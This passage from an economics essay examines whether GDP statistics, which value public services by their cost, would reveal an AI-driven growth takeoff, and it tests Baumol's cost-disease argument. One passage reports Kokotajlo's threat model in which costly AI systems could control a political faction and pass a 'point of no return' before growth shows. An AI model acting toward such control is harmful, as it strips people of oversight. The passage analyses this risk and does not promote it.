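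The convention could still affect a definition with a sharp threshold. If 20% of output is measured by cost, measured growth reaches 30% only when true growth reaches 37.5% (30 / 0.8). If output doubled in four years, measured output would take nearly five years to double. The error also compounds. After ten years of 30% true growth, output would be almost 14 times its starting level, but measured output would have grown to less than nine times its starting level. These figures assume that public pay keeps up with other incomes, so that the cost-measured share stays at 20%. If public pay fell behind, the share would shrink and the accounts would understate growth by less.

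Measuring public services by their cost distorts growth statistics most if AI improves government before business, because a country that measured all its public services this way would record no growth from those improvements.

Measuring services by their cost could even make the start of a takeoff look like a recession. Suppose pay in these services is 10% of GDP, and AI lets governments do the same work with a fifth fewer staff. Measured GDP falls by 2%, although the public receives the same services. As with the claims office in Case 1, measured GDP recovers only when the departing staff find other work, and even then it only returns to its original level.

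Output per hour could rise while GDP falls. If those services account for 15% of hours worked, losing a fifth of their staff removes 3% of hours and 2% of output, so measured output per hour rises by about 1%. The rise comes only from the shift in work away from these services, which record less output per hour than the rest of the economy.

### Would GDP show a takeoff in time?

Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that AI could transform the economy without the statistics showing it. They accept that statistics offices are slow to include new kinds of product and that quality adjustments contain errors. But to hide explosive growth, the errors would have to be large and all in the same direction, and statisticians would have to leave them uncorrected. Studies of past revisions in the United States and other G7 countries found that early GDP estimates were not systematically too low. Erdil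 and Besiroglu also expect a fast-growing economy to spend more on its statistics.

The studies of revisions provide little evidence about unpriced services, because early and revised estimates follow the same rules and would both omit a claims office's gain from AI. Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is more secure than this evidence alone would make it, because growth of 30% would still show up in the statistics under those rules.

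Free services such as Wikipedia and web search may also add growth that the statistics miss. By one estimate, counting free content would have raised US growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014. Free AI tools would have to add more than 30 times as much to hide even one percentage point of annual growth.

Philip Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could, in principle, advance many times faster with little change in real GDP growth. According to *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation*, even machines that did all human work might not raise measured growth once new goods are taken into account.

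The difficulty is that statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. A product that did not exist last year had no share, so its arrival adds nothing to measured growth, however much people like it. Suppose AI keeps creating products so attractive that people spend only 2% of their money on older ones. If output of the older products doubles every year while output of the newer ones grows by 1%, measured growth is 2% of 100% plus 98% of 1%, or about 3%, which looks normal. These conditions are unusual, because producers usually expand output of a popular new product quickly, and that expansion counts. But the example shows that a very large change can stay out of GDP for reasons other than the convention.

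Kokotajlo objects that GDP would move too late. He thinks the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come years before growth accelerates. To speed up the whole economy, AI systems must be cheaper than the workers they replace, and companies need time to design and test products and build factories. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to do that, but it might be able to control a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best systems for themselves, so that few businesses could use them.

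Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on its old path, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He accepts that one parallel proves little, and that growth could accelerate before the point of no return. One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so growth should rise at least a little first. He replies that AI able to do 30% of human tasks, his rough requirement for faster growth, might already be able to do the few that matter for a loss of control.

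Erdil and Besiroglu could be right that a takeoff would eventually show up in GDP, and Kokotajlo could be right that it would show up too late to help. The way statisticians measure output strengthens Kokotajlo's case, because the convention hides part of the early, modest growth that might serve as a warning. Measured productivity can also fall while firms are still reorganising around AI, a pattern known as the J-curve.

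Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide. Share prices respond at once to new expectations, including mistaken ones. A paper co-written by Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, uses a similar signal, the amount companies invest in AI. If the last dollar they invest just breaks even, spending on this scale implies that productivity will soon rise by a factor of about 2.7. The paper contrasts this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to total factor productivity over ten years. But investment reflects companies' expectations, and they can overinvest.

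### Nordhaus's tests on recent data

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether advances in computing and AI were about to make growth rise faster and faster, which he called an economic singularity. He concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats three of his tests every month.

| Nordhaus's test | Result on 1 July 2026, or reason for dropping it |
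|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Dropped: estimates are hard to keep up to date and to interpret |
| Productivity growth is rising | Neutral, for both labour and total factor productivity |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising faster than output | Dropped: a takeoff could push the ratio either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
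| Productivity growth outside the accounts is rising | Dropped for now: no regular data |

Capital's share is the part of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. It should approach 100% if machines come to do nearly all the work.

The Stanford researchers added other series, such as interest rates and energy use, to make twelve indicators. For each one, they fit a trend to data that usually runs from 1997 to 2019 and simulate how far the series might drift by chance around its 2010 level. A value higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. In July they rated six indicators neutral, four mild and two strong, and saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. Real interest rates had moved from neutral in an earlier version to mild.

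Six signals out of twelve is more than chance would produce. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the twelve would exceed the 80% line on average, and 0.6 the 95% line. But the two strong signals, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were both rising long before language models existed. The method compares today's value with the 2010 level, so any series that has kept rising gets a high rating. The researchers chose this deliberately because they count a persistent trend as evidence. Output growth and the two measures of productivity growth are better indicators of a recent effect of AI, and all three are neutral.

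Those three series are also the ones the convention can distort. The researchers dropped some tests, including the one for missing growth. They plan to add it using the Lab's GDP-B project, which measures the value of new and free goods and so may not cover gains in a benefits office.

### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the previous decade (Fortune, February 2026). Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve, argued that the United States was leaving the investment phase and starting to see the benefits of AI. In the UK, growth in output per hour also rose, to 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

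Part of the rise in American productivity growth comes from a revised count of workers. Official figures first put job growth in 2025 at 584,000 and later at 181,000. The revision removed 403,000 jobs, about 0.25% of a workforce of about 165 million, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of a point of the extra 1.3 points of growth. AI is one possible explanation for the rest. Output grew at a healthy rate while employers added few people, which would happen if AI let firms do more with the same staff. But it would also happen if firms were reluctant to hire and got more work out of the staff they had.

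*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article republished by the Australian newspaper The Nightly in February 2026, makes the sceptical case. It cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues, in which executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. The article compares AI with personal computers, which raised American productivity in the 1990s only after firms such as retailers had rebuilt their logistics around them.

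The survey is useful evidence about 2025 but weaker evidence about later months, because companies' use of AI agents has grown quickly. Managers who see no gain may also be wrong, particularly in services where output is poorly measured. The industry data are inconclusive, though Cakir Melek and Miller's finding that AI adoption explains little of the US rise supports the sceptics.

Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford lab whose tracker still rated labour productivity growth neutral in July. The two findings are compatible because the tracker compares current growth with a period that includes the boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when 2.7% growth was ordinary. One year at that rate is probably not unusual enough to count as evidence, but several more years like 2025 would be.

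The figures may also understate growth for reasons unrelated to public services. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that measured US GDP growth has been about 0.3 percentage points too low because the statistics omit most of the chip designer Nvidia's US income. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* says the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. With 14% of GDP measured by cost, government productivity would have to grow by about 2% a year for that convention to hide as much growth as the Nvidia omission does now.

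### How fast is the AI sector growing?

Some economists measure AI production directly instead of waiting for its effects to appear in GDP. Korinek and McKelvey estimated the output of the US AI sector, and the Peterson Institute for International Economics published a policy brief on their results in May 2026. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research in other roles.

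They start with the electricity data centres use, and calculate how many hours the chips ran from the types of chip and the power each type draws. They then multiply those hours by the rent customers pay for each type. This puts US spending on AI computing at $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Next, they imagine AI as an island that trades with the rest of the economy. They add AI companies' margins, subtract the electricity and labour the island buys, and get an "AI GDP" of about $251 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US scheduled airlines.

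Spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year, but Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the quality-adjusted volume of AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Most of the difference comes from their price index, which tracks the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests and adjusts for the longer answers models now write. They find that the price of a given level of performance fell by 94% a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much AI as a year earlier. With spending up 2.4-fold, the measured volume of answers to users rose about 39-fold. The volume of work on developing new models rose about ninefold, and the two together rose about 24-fold, an increase of roughly 2,300%.

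Epoch AI measured prices on five benchmarks and found a similar fall of about 13-fold a year since 2023. The other inputs are less certain. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their computing between serving users and developing models, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split.

The 2,300% growth figure measures what AI companies supply. A post on the blog Conversable Economist argues that it does not measure what the extra AI is worth to buyers, because more speed and power may add little value beyond a certain point. Korinek and McKelvey's own figures support this. At 2023 prices, their AI GDP for 2025 comes to about $31 trillion, roughly the size of the whole US economy, and nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. In the claims office, a model 16 times cheaper to run could save at most the £0.2 million licence fee, and it would not produce 16 times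 as many decisions.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that the quality improvements would have added 4 points to US GDP growth in 2025 if all of them had passed straight into final goods and services, and they treat this as an upper bound. The convention could not account for a missing gain that large, because government is 14% of GDP and its productivity would have had to rise by almost 30% in a year. Gains to business customers would mostly appear in those businesses' own output, so it is more likely that most of the 4 points never reached users.

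Korinek and McKelvey compare AI with semiconductors, whose output soared for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest, because their prices fell almost as fast as output rose. They expect AI to depart from this pattern if it becomes a close substitute for workers. Buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of the price of last year's model, the price would stop falling so fast, and growth in AI output would contribute more directly to GDP. Economists could look for this shift in AI prices and the sector's share of spending, where it would show up earlier than in total GDP.

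### AI accounts and electricity

Statistics offices are starting to work on figures for AI to accompany GDP. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain that national accountants sometimes build a "satellite account" for an activity that spans several industries. To fill the gap in the US figures on AI software, Highfill and colleagues suggest using data from private vendors, company accounts and official figures on occupations at software firms.

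The UK plans something similar. In September 2026 the ONS set out its approach in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. It has identified several groups of products relevant to AI, and will keep the account consistent with the principles of the national accounts. It still has to settle what counts as AI, and which country's output to include it in when, for example, a British council uses an American company's model on computers in Ireland.

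These accounts should show how much a country spends on AI, who supplies it and how much of it is imported. If they break the spending down by industry, they would also provide the data that Highfill and Samuels lacked. They will not show what a public service achieves with AI, such as the claims office's extra decisions in Case 2. Brookings proposes accounts that also record how AI moves workers between jobs and changes how households spend their time. It also proposes an index of AI use that combines surveys with AI companies' usage records.

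Electricity use avoids many of these problems because meters record it without price indexes or quality adjustments. The Stanford researchers rate growth in US electricity generation as mild evidence of a transformation and growth in total energy use as neutral. Data centres account for only part of electricity demand, which also rises with hot weather and electric car use.

Electricity also understates how fast AI is growing. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, AI's electricity bill doubled in 2025 while its computing power tripled, because newer chips do more with each unit of energy. Power use also doesn't measure whether the output is useful, since a data centre uses the same power to draft a letter whether a caseworker throws it away or it settles a claim.

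## Testing the claim that slow sectors will hold back growth from AI

AI could transform some industries but raise total growth only a little if essential industries improve slowly. An industry or activity that limits growth in this way is called a bottleneck. Part of the case for expecting bottlenecks is that measured productivity has grown slowly for decades in services such as health care, education and public administration. Productivity is also hardest to measure in these services.

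### Baumol's argument

Baumol's 1967 model has one sector where output per worker rises every year, such as car manufacturing, and one where it never changes. The usual example of the second is a string quartet, which takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago.

Workers can move between the sectors, so wages rise in both. A car factory can cover the higher wage with higher output per worker, so the cost of a car stays the same. The whole pay rise is added to the cost of a concert because the quartet's output doesn't rise. Concerts become steadily more expensive relative to cars.

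If buyers gave up concerts as the price rose, the stagnant sector would shrink. Baumol asked what happens to growth if they keep buying cars and concerts in the same proportion. Suppose each sector starts with half the workers, and output per worker in the car factories grows by 3% a year. The quartets then employ a growing share of all workers, reaching about 81% after 50 years and 95% after 100. Growth in total output per worker falls from 1.5% a year at the start to about 0.6% after 50 years and less than 0.2% after 100. It falls because fewer and fewer people work in the car factories, even though the factories improve as fast as ever. "Disease" is a slightly misleading word for this, because people in the model have more cars and more concerts every year.

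### From cost disease to weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the argument to AI. It describes production as many tasks, each done by people or machines, and AI as the latest technology that moves tasks from people to machines. Its main assumption concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much people switch from one task or product to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is below one, tasks are complements. When a task becomes cheaper, people use somewhat more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it.

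In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Nearly every task is eventually automated, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still receive about two-thirds of income. The few tasks left to workers are essential, so those tasks stay expensive.

The same model produces explosive growth if machines can do everything. If AI also does every research task, income becomes infinite in finite time. Partial automation can also produce explosive growth if the elasticity is exactly one and machines do enough of the work.

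Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much the elasticity matters. They imagine that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and that nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive | Output if half does |
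|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.2 | × 1.3 |
| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| 0.75 | × 3.4 | × 8 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 2%, because software is only about 2% of GDP. Infinitely productive AI for half of all paid work, which makes up a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 18%. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, making the other 95% infinitely productive would raise output about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 20-fold at 0.5. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists know only roughly.

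The value of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for substitution between tasks. They also note that computers' share of income in US private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. This would happen if computers and other inputs were complements. Errors in price indexes do not affect the figure because it is a share of money income. But it describes machines that could do a limited range of tasks, and the share might behave differently for an AI system that could do most of a worker's job.

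Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also concludes that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of essential tasks, or "weak links".

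Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. Erdil and Besiroglu object that many bottleneck arguments don't include an estimate of how much growth the bottleneck would allow. They add that AI systems able to replace workers would let an economy build labour as it builds machines. In their simplest model, an economy that invests about a fifth of its output grows by 30% a year if a system that does one worker's job costs about $15,000 to build.

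That calculation assumes AI can do the essential tasks, while forecasts of slow growth assume that some of them will need people for decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks are calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Productivity statistics can't show which assumption is right, but they influence which sectors economists expect to be slow.

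### An example with two sectors

Suppose total output is 2AB / (A + B), where A is the output of industries that AI improves quickly and B is the output of public services. This is equivalent to Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and half of all spending going to each sector at the start. A and B both begin at 1, so total output is also 1.

| A | B | Output | Highest possible output, however large A becomes | Share of spending on B |
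|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 2 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 99% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 83% |
| 100 | 2 | 3.92 | 4 | 98% |

If AI raises A tenfold and B stays at 1, output rises to 1.82. A further tenfold rise in A adds only 0.16, and output can never pass 2. People are still nearly twice as well off as before. Coey (2025) similarly argues that slow total growth is compatible with large gains in living standards and radical change in much of the economy.

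Now suppose that AI has also doubled what public services achieve with the same staff, but statisticians measure the services' output by their inputs and still record B as 1. True total output is 3.33 and the limit is 4, but an economist who relied on the official figure for B would put the limit at 2. Measured GDP would also be too low. If both sectors had improved at steady rates, and statisticians had weighted each sector's growth by its share of spending, measured output would have roughly doubled while true output more than tripled.

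The economist would be right that there is a limit but wrong about where it is. Once A has reached 10, doubling it again raises output by only 5% if B is 1, while doubling B raises output by 83%. If public services are a bottleneck, an AI system that improves them is worth far more than their size suggests. The convention hides that gain.

### Which signs of cost disease the accounts create

Economists who say that government suffers from cost disease usually cite slow productivity growth, rising relative prices, and rising shares of spending and employment. Under the output-equals-inputs convention, the first two would appear regardless of how public services actually performed.

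Suppose pay rises by 3% a year throughout the economy and private firms become 2% more productive each year. Private firms' prices then rise by about 1% a year, while the implied price of a public service rises by 3% because it follows pay. After 30 years, the service appears to cost about 80% more relative to private goods. If public offices had matched private firms' productivity growth, the true relative price would not have changed, but the published figures would be the same.

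| Sign of cost disease | Does the convention create it? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| No productivity growth | Yes | – |
| A rising relative price | Yes, if public pay keeps up with other pay | – |
| A rising share of spending | No | Richer or older populations, political choices |
| A rising share of employment | No | Growing demand, jobs moving abroad from other industries |
| Slower growth in the whole economy as public services expand | Partly | Slower progress elsewhere |

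The result in the last row is partly arithmetic. If output grows by 2% in the rest of the economy and the inputs to public services do not grow, measured GDP growth is 1.72% when those services are 14% of the economy and 1.6% when they are 20%. Measured growth would slow in this way even if public services were improving quickly.

Spending and employment are better evidence, because governments record the money and the staff directly. But productivity explains only part of how they change. Heys reports that health care rose from 28.0% of UK public service spending in 1997 to 39.8% in 2025, while defence fell from 14.4% to 9.1%. Defence's share fell even though its measured productivity growth is zero by definition, and health care, whose productivity Heys describes as relatively strong, gained the most. We would not expect this from Baumol's argument alone. A government that wants fewer soldiers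 and more hospitals will shift spending this way at any rate of productivity growth.

The convention cannot explain slow growth in private services, which have prices. It also does not affect Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates, which cover the US private business sector. Private services have their own measurement problems, though. For example, price indexes based on hourly rates hide productivity gains in law and accounting.

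### What the tests have found

The best test of cost disease in government is to count what public services do and check whether productivity still stagnates. Heys uses the ONS's public service productivity series to argue that public services are not inherently stagnant. With 1997 set at 100, productivity reached a pre-pandemic peak of 104.7. Without the series' adjustments for quality, it would have fallen to 97.0.

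The British rise of 4.7% in 22 years refutes the claim that public services cannot become more productive, but Baumol's argument depends only on their improving more slowly than the rest of the economy. The rise is about 0.2% a year, while in Jones and Tonetti's data, total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. The countries and periods differ, but the gap is wide. All of the British gain comes from the quality adjustments, which depend partly on exam grades, and the total includes services, such as defence, that cannot show a gain.

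Private services in the United States provide stronger evidence against cost disease, at least for a time. US labour productivity growth doubled after 1995, from an average of 1.3% a year since 1973. In *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, Triplett and Bosworth (2003) found that growth had sped up in 15 of 22 service industries compared with 1977–95. In *Services Productivity in the United States*, they reported that output per hour in services was growing as fast as in the rest of the economy, and declared that "Baumol's disease has been cured". Information technology contributed much to this growth. According to their book *Productivity in the U.S. Services Sector*, service industries accounted for 80% of information technology's contribution to US labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2001.

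That is an encouraging precedent for AI, since a general-purpose technology raised productivity in industries that economists had considered slow. But the improvement may not have lasted, because US productivity growth fell by more than half after 2004. It may not have been widespread either. Hartwig, in *Productivity Growth in Service Industries*, cites studies that traced America's lead over Europe to relatively few service industries, where growth did not speed up in Europe. The findings are also weak evidence about government offices, schools and most American hospitals, which are outside the business sector.

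Over a longer period, the evidence supports Baumol. Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, used data on US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that industries with slow technical progress had faster price increases and slower growth in real output. As these industries took a larger share of the economy, overall productivity growth fell. Their falling relative output suggests that buyers switched away from them to some extent, instead of keeping the fixed proportions of Baumol's example.

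Where statisticians measure output by inputs, low productivity growth and a rising price are two ways of stating the same calculation, so including such industries automatically strengthens the result on prices. Nordhaus (2002) had earlier constructed a series called "well-measured output", which leaves out industries whose output is poorly measured or measured by inputs. A test confined to the remaining industries would avoid the problem.

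Economists still disagree about the theory. In Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, Pete Klenow strongly agreed with it because prices clearly rise faster in industries with slow productivity growth. David Cutler was uncertain because health care has seen a lot of technical change. Nordhaus disagreed, despite his own findings, and said the effect could go either way depending on the demand for labour.

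### Workers who change sector and patients who live longer

Measured productivity in services could also be too low because of who works there. Alwyn Young's *Structural Transformation, the Mismeasurement of Productivity Growth, and the Cost Disease of Services* (2014) assumes that people tend to take the jobs they do best, so a growing industry has to recruit people who are less suited to it. Suppose the invented claims office has 100 caseworkers who each make 1,000 decisions a year, and it hires 25 factory workers who can each make only 800. The average falls by 4%, to 960, although the original caseworkers and their tools are as good as before. If the factory loses its least productive workers, its average rises.

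To test this, Young needed changes in employment that productivity had not caused. He used changes in defence spending, which move workers between industries for military reasons. He found that workers' average productivity fell substantially as an industry's share of employment grew, but the estimate was imprecise. He concluded that productivity may have grown at similar rates in goods and services, after accounting for changes in who worked in each sector.

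Young's result weakens the case that technology advances slowly in services, but it does less to rule out services as a bottleneck on growth. If a country needs many more nurses, and the people it can recruit are less suited to nursing than its current nurses, expanding the service will be expensive even if medical technology is advancing quickly.

A better measure of output can greatly change estimates of medical prices. Cutler, McClellan, Newhouse and colleagues (1998), in *Are Medical Prices Declining?*, studied heart attack treatment in the United States between 1983 and 1994. An index of the prices of individual services, similar to the one in the official consumer price index, rose over the period. But after they adjusted for the extra time that patients lived, using plausible values of a year of life, the cost of treating a heart attack fell by about 1% a year after general inflation.

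Cutler, Ghosh, Messer and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to 80 conditions in *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States*. They compared spending on older Americans with changes in their health from 1999 to 2012 and estimated that the productivity of their medical care grew 1.5% a year, faster than the long-run rate for US business. Care for heart and circulatory disease improved greatly, but care for bone, joint and muscle problems cost more without making patients healthier.

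These estimates depend on the value placed on a year of life and on how much of the improvement in health comes from medicine rather than, say, less smoking. Even so, they make it hard to treat health care as a single slow sector. An economist asking whether AI will face a bottleneck there should look at particular treatments.

### What would reveal a bottleneck

A bottleneck limits growth whether or not the accounts measure it well. Some services need human time because that time is what people want. A person with dementia may need company during the night, and a machine that shortened the visit would provide less of the service. But people claiming benefits want a correct decision quickly, and few care how long a caseworker spent on it. Under the output-equals-inputs convention, the night carer and the claims office would both show zero productivity growth, although AI could speed up only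 the claims office. Measured stagnation therefore can't establish whether a sector is a bottleneck.

Rising spending on public services would not settle the matter either, because it could happen whether or not they had improved. In the two-sector example, once A reaches 10, public services take 91% of spending if they have not improved and 83% if they have doubled their output. A direct measure of output would distinguish the two cases, because B would be 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The measure would have to account for quality and for new ways of providing a service that replace old ones.

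Studies of individual tasks can show how large a gain is possible before it arrives. If AI can speed up only part of a service, the rest limits the total gain. In the invented breast screening programme, reading the images takes a quarter of the budget. Even if AI read them for free, the cost of screening each woman would fall by only 25%, so productivity could rise by no more than a third. A larger gain would require changes to how staff invite women and take the images.

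The calculation needs evidence about both what AI can do and what people will accept. A school might find that an AI tutor explains fractions as well as a teacher, but that pupils stop working when no adult is in the room. Supervision would then be the task that limits the school, and a study that timed only the explanations would not measure it.

Waiting times can reveal whether a slow service is holding back other industries. Suppose a planning office decides 1,000 building applications a year, and AI lets architects submit 1,500 instead of 1,000. The backlog grows by 500 a year, so after two years a new application waits a year before the office reaches it. If the office used AI to decide 1,500 with the same staff, there would be no backlog. The office's output, measured by its costs, would be the same in both cases.

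Queues for free services can also grow because a government has cut the budget or made more people eligible. So researchers could compare areas where architects adopted AI early with areas where they adopted it late, and check whether queues grew more in the first group. They would then need to check whether builders put up more homes after an office shortened its queue. If a shortage of bricklayers was the main bottleneck, faster decisions would add few homes.
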